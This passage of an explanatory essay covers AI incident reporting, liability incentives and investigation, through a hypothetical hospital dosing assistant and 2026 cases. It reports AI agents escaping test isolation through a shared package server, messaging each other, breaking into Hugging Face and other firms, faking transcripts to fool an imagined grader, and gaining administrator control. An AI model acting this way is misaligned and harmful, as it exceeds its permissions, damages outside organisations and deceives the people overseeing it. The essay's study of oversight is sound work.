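Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, and the permissions and passwords it had. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A model's or operator's belief that a target is simulated may explain an incident, but the member would still have to report it. This rule would have settled whether to report Anthropic's break-ins of July 2026 long before the company decided how far to blame its models.

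Cybersecurity Dive and Axios give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential initial report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

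The duty to publish is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, so a cautious lawyer could probably delay publication. The other deadlines are still tight. A SAFE member that took 29 days, as OpenAI did to notify Services Australia, would have had one day left to publish its preliminary report.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and turn them into tests, detection rules and recommended settings that anyone could use. Its reviews would cover the safeguards, tools and people around a model as well as the model itself. SAFE would supplement, not replace, members' existing legal duties, such as mandatory reports to governments.

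The draft would help hospital C less than it would help Hugging Face. The missing unit involves no unauthorised access, so it is not on the list. An assistant that marks slow orders as emergencies might count as a near miss, but the draft is mainly about security.

SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as the current request for comments. The alliance had more than 120 members by August, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined. Two of those three had just disclosed the break-ins that prompted the proposal.

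### Companies are not pilots

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the software around an agent can serve as its flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does. This is a good way to preserve evidence, but ASRS relies on pilots sending NASA their own written accounts. Flight recorders are mainly for investigating accidents, which ASRS excludes. SAFE would ask a company for both its own account of what went wrong and the recording, and would offer no immunity for either.

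The draft, as quoted in TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, says that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish, a newsletter, concludes that lawyers suing a member could demand the records the member kept for SAFE. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy security chief, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. Security teams have long exchanged warnings. But it is easy to welcome a draft, and companies' willingness to share will be tested when a member has to report something that could lose it a lawsuit.

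Removing names also protects companies less well than it protects pilots. NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots in one month, so an anonymous report could have come from any of thousands of people. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If SAFE published an anonymous account of an unreleased model that broke out of a hacking test, many readers could guess which company made it.

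Research on other industries suggests that companies respond to confidentiality differently from individuals. *Making sense of inter-organizational 'safe spaces' in business regulation* (Etienne, 2015) draws on about 60 interviews to study how chemical and oil companies in France and Britain shared information on incidents. These companies worried about lawsuits, their reputations and competitors. Etienne concluded that confidential forums for companies are usually fragile, whereas several industries have made them work for individual employees. Earlier studies that Etienne reviews found that some companies gamed the rules and released partial, carefully managed information when regulators promised leniency for self-reported violations.

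One strong counterexample is the institute that US nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident, where they discuss each other's performance in private. Joseph Rees, who studied it, judged it remarkably successful but doubted that secrecy was the reason. He gave more credit to the institute's authority over its members and to the standards they came to share. If he is right, SAFE's power to discipline a member that hides an incident may matter more than its promise of confidentiality.

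A pilot must also consider that someone else may have seen the mistake. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without waiting for a report, whereas the public usually learns of an AI incident only when the provider chooses to disclose it. This weakens the case for copying the waiver. Immunity is worth $2,000 to the pilot in the example because the FAA has a 1 in 5 chance of finding out, but it is worth almost nothing to a developer that expects its logs to stay private. Better ways to trace an agent to its operator, and monitoring by the organisations that agents break into, would make discovery more likely. Hugging Face, for instance, announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause.

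Accascina is concerned that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. SAFE's members would run it, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation says no single vendor would control the findings, but the members as a group would still decide what counts as an incident and what to tell the public. Accascina suggests keeping individual reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that outsiders can review. This seems right, since a small company or hospital outside the alliance may have the same flaw as a member.

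An alternative closer to ASRS would take reports from individuals who work with AI, such as pharmacists and engineers. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. However, a reporter on a team of five engineers would be easy to identify, and an investigator could expose them just by asking questions. The scheme would therefore need to protect reporters from their employers as well as from regulators.

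### Why a company might hide an accident and share an attack

AI companies may publish security failures and keep safety failures quiet, the opposite of what is usually expected of security and safety engineers. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop, McGregor (2026) argues that companies need records of accidents to improve their products, but that collecting them is "politically challenging" because the same records can support a product liability claim. McGregor, who runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, calls AI security technically and bureaucratically hard but "commercially simpler", because companies already cooperate on it.

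Suppose B discovers that its assistant guesses missing units. If B does nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that a child suffers an injury and the family sues. The claim is worth $1 million, or $5 million if the family can prove that B knew about the flaw. The family could prove this only with a report that B had sent to an exchange, and would have a 50 per cent chance of getting it. Reporting and repairing the flaw would cut the chance of an injury to 4 per cent.

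If B does nothing, its expected cost is 10% × $1 million = $100,000. If it repairs the flaw and reports it, a claim is worth $3 million on average, and the expected cost is

4% × $3 million = $120,000.

Reporting the flaw would prevent more than half of the injuries, but it would cost B more than the $40,000 needed to repair the flaw without telling anyone. B would probably choose the quiet repair, and the other companies whose products guess units would not learn about the flaw.

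Reports of attacks are easier to share than reports of safety hazards because a criminal takes much of the blame and other companies face the same attackers. The evidence on AI companies mostly fits this account. Piao and colleagues found that AI companies' disclosure policies accept reports of unauthorised access to data much more readily than reports of made-up output. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange also mainly covers weaknesses that attackers could use.

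Some disclosures seem to contradict it. Anthropic published its models' visa applications, and *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed six more incidents in September. These companies had reasons to disclose, because other organisations were already finding their agents. Events like the visa applications also injured nobody, so there were few people who might sue. A better test would be whether a developer volunteers a series of near misses involving medical advice.

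However, AI may not be reversing anything. In 1974 an airline also kept its near miss to itself, and aviation became open about safety after governments gave individuals a confidential channel for reports and a reason to use it. US law now protects the sharing of cyber threats but has no general equivalent for AI accidents, so some of the difference McGregor describes may come from the law rather than from AI itself.

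That imbalance could also affect how companies classify incidents. McGregor notes that if a hosted model complies with a request it is supposed to refuse, the misuse can count as a security incident. A company that gets legal protection only for security reports has a reason to describe a dangerous answer as a successful attack, even when the user asked an innocent question.

McGregor suggests that governments could help solve this problem as buyers, since they use a lot of AI themselves and so have their own interest in collecting accident reports. A public hospital could buy an assistant only if the seller agreed to report wrong doses. B would then weigh the risk of a lawsuit against losing the sale.

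### What the injured family needs

A family whose child received 660 milligrams may need B's report to prove what B knew. In the example, the family could lose $4 million if a safe harbour keeps the report secret, and B would have less reason to prevent the next injury. Legislators who offer immunity to AI companies would have to explain this to the people those companies harm. Flores doubts that they would agree, especially after the break-ins of summer 2026.

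The conflict depends on whom the safe harbour protects. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to punish independent researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and they supply legal wording for the promise. These researchers lack such protection now, and many keep their findings to themselves. Such a promise takes nothing from an injured child, because the researcher didn't cause the injury and the report adds evidence. Protecting a pharmacist from dismissal for reporting a near miss is also easy to defend.

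Protecting the company is harder. ASRS avoids most of the difficulty by excluding accidents. Hospital C could do the same. Its confidential system would cover the wrong doses that a pharmacist catches, while the one or two a year that reach a child would go to independent investigators with the names attached. But a near miss at C in March can matter a great deal to a family at another hospital in June, because it may show that B had already been warned. As a compromise, a court could learn when B received a warning and which flaw it concerned, but not who sent it or what that person admitted.

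A safe harbour can also protect the report without protecting the facts behind it. The family couldn't use what B wrote to SAFE, but it could still demand B's test results and logs. Suppose these give it a 50 per cent chance of proving that B knew, whether or not B reports:

| What B does | Cost if only a report could prove that B knew | Cost if B's own records could prove it, and the report is protected |
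|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Repairs the flaw quietly | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Repairs the flaw and reports it | $120,000 | $120,000 |

When the facts are available anyway, doing nothing becomes the most expensive choice and reporting no longer costs extra. A small reward, such as a reduced fine, could then persuade B to report the flaw instead of repairing it quietly. The reward should reduce only the government's penalties, much as the FAA waives its own fines, and not the family's compensation.

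This works only if the records exist. If SAFE's members have to keep their logs and other companies are allowed to delete theirs, joining SAFE makes a company easier to sue. A duty to keep logs should therefore apply to everyone who runs the same kind of system. Hospital C's plan to delete the full text after a month would be a problem, because a family may not connect a child's illness with the dose until later.

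*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) observes that companies that volunteer information now get more scrutiny than those that don't. It proposes letting companies combine their reports and remove names, with clear rules on confidentiality. This would help a government see how often agents escape from tests, but not an injured family, since a combined report may not identify the product or the date.

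A single report is unlikely to serve both learning and compensation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages reports from the people with the most useful information, and it suggests separate systems. Hospital C could use a confidential account from the pharmacist to improve its checks, and keep a separate factual record of the dose, the software version and the outcome that the family can see.

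## Investigating an incident and publishing the findings

If a child at hospital C receives the 660 milligrams, the hospital has to find out why before it can prevent another overdose. Its safety staff and security staff could hold separate inquiries, but both would interview the same pharmacist and copy the same log. A joint inquiry can serve both groups if it collects what each needs at every step:

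| Step | For safety staff | For security staff |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | The weight, the dose and the screen the pharmacist saw | Edit history, logins and network logs |
| Rebuild the sequence | Which checks failed, and when | What access an intruder or agent gained, and when |
| Look for causes | Staffing, procedures, the form and the model | Permissions, unrepaired flaws and alerts that staff dismissed |
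| Decide what to withhold | Names of patients and staff | Details that would help an attacker before the repair |
| Publish | Precautions for other hospitals | Signs of the same attack to look for |
| Check the repairs | Whether wrong doses have become rarer | Whether a tester can still get in |

The search for causes is the step investigators are most tempted to cut short. If the assistant misread a weight entered without a unit, they can blame the model and stop there. But replacing the model would not change the decision to use a form that allows this, or the decision about how many pharmacists work at night.

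### Which records to keep

The first step is to preserve evidence, because repairs or delay can destroy it. Installing a new version of the assistant may remove the old one, and hospital C deletes the full text of its logs after a month. After Chinese hackers used a stolen signing key to read US officials' email in 2023, Microsoft could not establish how they got the key, partly because it no longer had the relevant logs.

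To investigate an agent, people need:

- the exact model version and settings, with a copy they can run again;
- everything the agent read, including instructions, documents and messages from other agents;
- every action it took and every reply it received, each with a time;
- its written reasoning;
- the passwords and permissions it held;
- network logs and other records that the agent could not alter; and
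- the alerts that staff saw, and what they decided to do about them.

An engineer can protect a log by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of hashes. But the chain stays intact if an agent supplies false information when the entry is first written, so investigators at hospital C would compare the assistant's log with an independent record, such as the drug cabinet's count.

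### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. The agents discovered that they could leave each other messages on this server, and then found a way through it to the internet.

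METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets are impossible in this way.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. Early news reports said they wanted to steal the answers, but METR found that they had already worked out how to produce them. The agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had no such check, so an agent could have passed by simply submitting the answer.

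According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached one database and five customer datasets that were apparently related to the test. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in any software it shipped. The agents also used a customer's account at another company for storage and broke into a customer's program running on the cloud platform Modal. By 19 July they had administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected.

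People at both companies learned of this in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents using the package server to communicate. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders discover that agents have had administrator control of it, and take it offline |
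| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to the server software's developer, JFrog. Hacking tests resume the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face passwords, and the companies compare evidence |
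| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |

Neither company could have reconstructed the attack alone. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and messages. The companies linked the attack to these agents because OpenAI found passwords that Hugging Face had already replaced, and because the name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, a fuller conversation that day could have identified the source three days sooner. When a company calls another about a break-in, the two should routinely compare technical traces, even if the caller thinks it is only a customer.

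### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's first accounts were short. By late July, Hugging Face had published a detailed technical timeline (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI then gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and published its full technical report on 26 August.

The report openly describes the warnings OpenAI missed. Agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and OpenAI trained the model that drove the attack while this was possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* says the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. This conclusion is useful to both communities because repairing only the server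 would have left the agents just as likely to look for another way out.

OpenAI recommends that companies use several independent safeguards, so that one flaw does not expose the whole system, and that they keep using AI agents to attack their own systems and find weaknesses. It promises to adopt stricter network isolation, tools to stop tests quickly, and training that discourages unauthorised access. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to all work in which models use tools. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

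OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert alone would not have been enough, because responders received one on 27 June, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule is probably the more important fix, because it changes what people must do when they are unsure. The report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. Other companies could learn a lot from that review, especially about why the on-call staff thought it was safe to continue.

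### What METR could examine

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed to answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they cooperated or hid their actions, and whether the test contributed.

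The investigators read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, along with the main message board, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it stops investigators from testing their explanations. Anthropic's researchers could rerun their models when they investigated the company's own break-ins. OpenAI could have kept one copy on an isolated machine for such tests.

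METR's agreement did not cover the events in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the planned repairs. METR did not assess whether training had encouraged the attack, or the claim that new monitoring would have caught it. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the experts were assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

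The investigators first planned to stay for two days and work from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way would tend to leave out agents that used the message board without joining the attack. Because METR pointed out these gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR says both extra visits substantially deepened its understanding.

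To check the collection, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. If 5 per cent of the actions were missing, the chance of finding all 100 would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although many transcripts were missing some of the agents' activity. Hospital C could similarly check how complete the assistant's log is by choosing 100 doses from the drug cabinet's records and looking for each one in the log.

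The agents had also tried to falsify their transcripts to deceive a grader they imagined. METR estimates that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands, all of them apparently small trials. It found no sign that agents had succeeded in deleting records afterwards, but could not rule it out. Agents had administrator control by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the message board on the 20th. Daily copies on a system the agents could not reach would have removed much of this doubt. The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

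The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because no human could read so much text in six days. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR saw no evidence that the model lied, but says that METR might not have noticed if it had. A model from another developer could have checked some of the work if OpenAI had been willing to let it read the transcripts.

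OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in a private version. METR responded by stating at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Every investigator who agrees to redactions should insist on the right to publish such a statement, so that readers can tell whether the redactions removed a few trade secrets or the main finding.

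METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about losing future invitations.

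METR did not list repairs, as OpenAI did, because they were outside its remit. It made its main recommendation in July, when it urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reported. Its findings do suggest one immediate repair. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would give agents less reason to attack other people's computers.

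### Where the time went

The delay before the public learns of an incident has three parts, each with a different remedy: the time from the event to its detection, from detection to notifying the affected party, and from that notification to publication.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day, or 37 to the full report |
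| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | About 2 months, if Google learned in late July | Unclear | Unclear, but about 7 weeks after Google learned |

The table's figure for Hugging Face is the time from the first breach on 11 July to the day OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents. Hugging Face noticed the breach within about two days.

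ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false Philadelphia murder tip described earlier. The police department flagged it as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

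A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of detection would have saved only six of the 81 days, while faster detection could have saved up to 72. Even so, nine days is a long time to delay a telephone call that would let detectives discard a false lead. The case is also a reason for companies to keep logs for longer than a month, because under hospital C's one-month rule the record would have been deleted about six weeks before anyone looked for it.

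Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report of 9 October, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. The police identified themselves in a statement, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. It seems right to let the affected party decide whether to be named, as long as the company still publishes what its model did.

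It is less clear when Google learned of its incident. Gemini broke into three companies in May during tests by the security firm Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) says Google found out at the end of July, but 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, says Irregular told Google in May. The July date has more support, since Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) also reports that Irregular informed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July. If the May date is right, Google waited about four months to tell the public, rather than the seven weeks implied by the July date.

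Google thought public disclosure unnecessary because the model stopped each time it realised that it had entered a real company. Google therefore saw no misalignment and compared the model to an ethical hacker who finds flaws for a reward. Stopping makes the incidents less serious, but an ethical hacker has permission to look, and these companies had given none. Other developers' need to check their tests also depends little on whether the model was misaligned. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (2026) notes that Google did not identify the companies. Outsiders therefore cannot easily establish when each company found out.

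Irregular considered the break-ins at all four developers a single issue, but the developers disclosed them separately, so the public learned about a shared fault one company at a time. A testing firm's contracts could allow it to publish a joint notice after, say, 30 days, without naming the developers if they object.

None of these intervals includes the time between the first warning and the event. At OpenAI, about 46 days passed between the team's observation in late May and the attack on Hugging Face. A company that reports only how quickly it responded after the event can look efficient while leaving out the period when it could have prevented the harm.

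### What accident boards can do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aircraft crashes, can subpoena evidence and choose its own questions, powers that METR lacked. It usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and a full report after a year or more.

The NTSB invites airlines and manufacturers to supply technical experts to its investigations, because they know the aircraft best, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. The companies can suggest conclusions, but the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. By law, nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although its investigators' factual findings can be admissible. The board also cannot release cockpit voice recordings to the public, though it can publish relevant parts of the transcript. A similar rule for agents' reasoning could protect trade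 secrets and users' privacy while still letting readers see the important passages.

The board makes recommendations but cannot order repairs. It keeps each recommendation open until it judges the response. The Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days, and the board publishes whether it considers the response acceptable. OpenAI's list of repairs would benefit from the same follow-up, since several items describe tools the company is still developing.

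The Cyber Safety Review Board was the nearest equivalent for hacking. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after hackers used SolarWinds software to break into the networks of US agencies. Its members, who were government officials and security experts from private companies, served part-time.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
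| Evidence | Can issue subpoenas | Relied on cooperation |
| Staff | Full-time investigators | Part-time members, with government support |
| After the report | Tracks each recommendation | Could not require a reply |

The review board completed three reports, one in 2022 on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, one in 2023 on a group of young extortionists called Lapsus$, and one in 2024 on the theft of US officials' Microsoft email. It never published a review of SolarWinds, although the president had ordered it to begin there.

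The board's best report, on Microsoft, concluded that the break-in was preventable and blamed the company's security culture as well as its technical errors. It also found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate explanation of how the key was stolen on its website for months, and had corrected it only after the board asked about it repeatedly. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and told Congress that the company was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it.

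The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so the new administration could stop its work without asking Congress. A statute would have made that harder, though it would not have guaranteed the board's independence. The NTSB is established by statute, and President Trump removed its vice chair later the same year.

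Part-time members also had conflicts of interest. Many of the people who understand large break-ins work for security companies that compete with the ones under investigation. Members could withdraw from a case, but the board then lost their expertise. The NTSB avoids most of this problem because its staff work full-time.

### Who should investigate

A company can start investigating its own agents within minutes because it has the logs, the model and the people who designed the test. It can also stop the agents before it understands their behavior. An outside board would have been too slow to contain OpenAI's agents on 20 July.

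Companies can also correct themselves, as Anthropic did when it revised its explanation of the July break-ins. While collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. This is a good argument for outside scrutiny, because just preparing the evidence made Anthropic look in places it had overlooked.

The main weakness of self-investigation is that the company decides how far the investigation goes. OpenAI's own report covers the warnings of May and June, but METR could not examine the training that preceded the attack or the repairs that followed it. Anthropic later gave METR broader terms, with an initial eight weeks instead of six days, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. But Anthropic agreed to these terms voluntarily, and another company could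 refuse them.

One workable arrangement would be for the company to contain the incident and issue the first public notice. For the most serious incidents, an outside body would then choose the period to examine, question staff, run the model and check the repairs. It could let the company remove working attack details and trade secrets from the published findings, but it would decide whether each deletion qualified. The body would also need computing power. METR's analysis cost about $400,000 in model access. A public board should either pay for such access or have a legal right to it, so that it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the company it is investigating.

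The hardest question is how many incidents to investigate in detail. An aviation board can examine crashes closely because there are few of them, but AI developers may find thousands of blocked attempts by AI systems to leave a test environment. A board for AI incidents could investigate every case in which a system broke into another organisation without being instructed to, plus a random sample of the cases that companies classified as less serious, to check whether they were classified correctly.

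### Signs that others learned something

Fortune reports that OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three break-ins. According to Forkast, two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them on 27 July. These events are good evidence that the disclosure had an effect, because Anthropic acknowledged the cause, the dates fit, and the search uncovered break-ins that two of the victims didn't know about.

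Anthropic also built a test inspired by parts of the attack on Hugging Face. Such a test is useful because researchers can run it again on the next model. In a replication of one of Anthropic's own break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that models whose outputs describe the scenario as a simulation may behave differently in a real one. It has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers can study it.

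JFrog, which is not an AI laboratory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in its own server software and to test patches. Any organisation that installs those patches gains some protection, even if it has not read about the incident.

Other changes are harder to attribute to OpenAI's publication. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training. Its own break-ins would explain that even if OpenAI had published nothing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, commended OpenAI's cooperation, but his praise is even weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether another company changed its servers. Google's silence until September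 suggests that one newspaper's questions put more pressure on it than disclosures by three competitors.

Hospital C could measure the effect of its own report with a comparison group. Suppose B sends the warning about missing units to its 70 hospitals, and the share whose forms require a unit rises from 30 to 90 per cent in three months. If the share among similar hospitals that did not receive the warning rises only from 30 to 35 per cent, the report probably caused most of the change. B would also know which seven hospitals still had forms that did not require a unit, and could telephone them.
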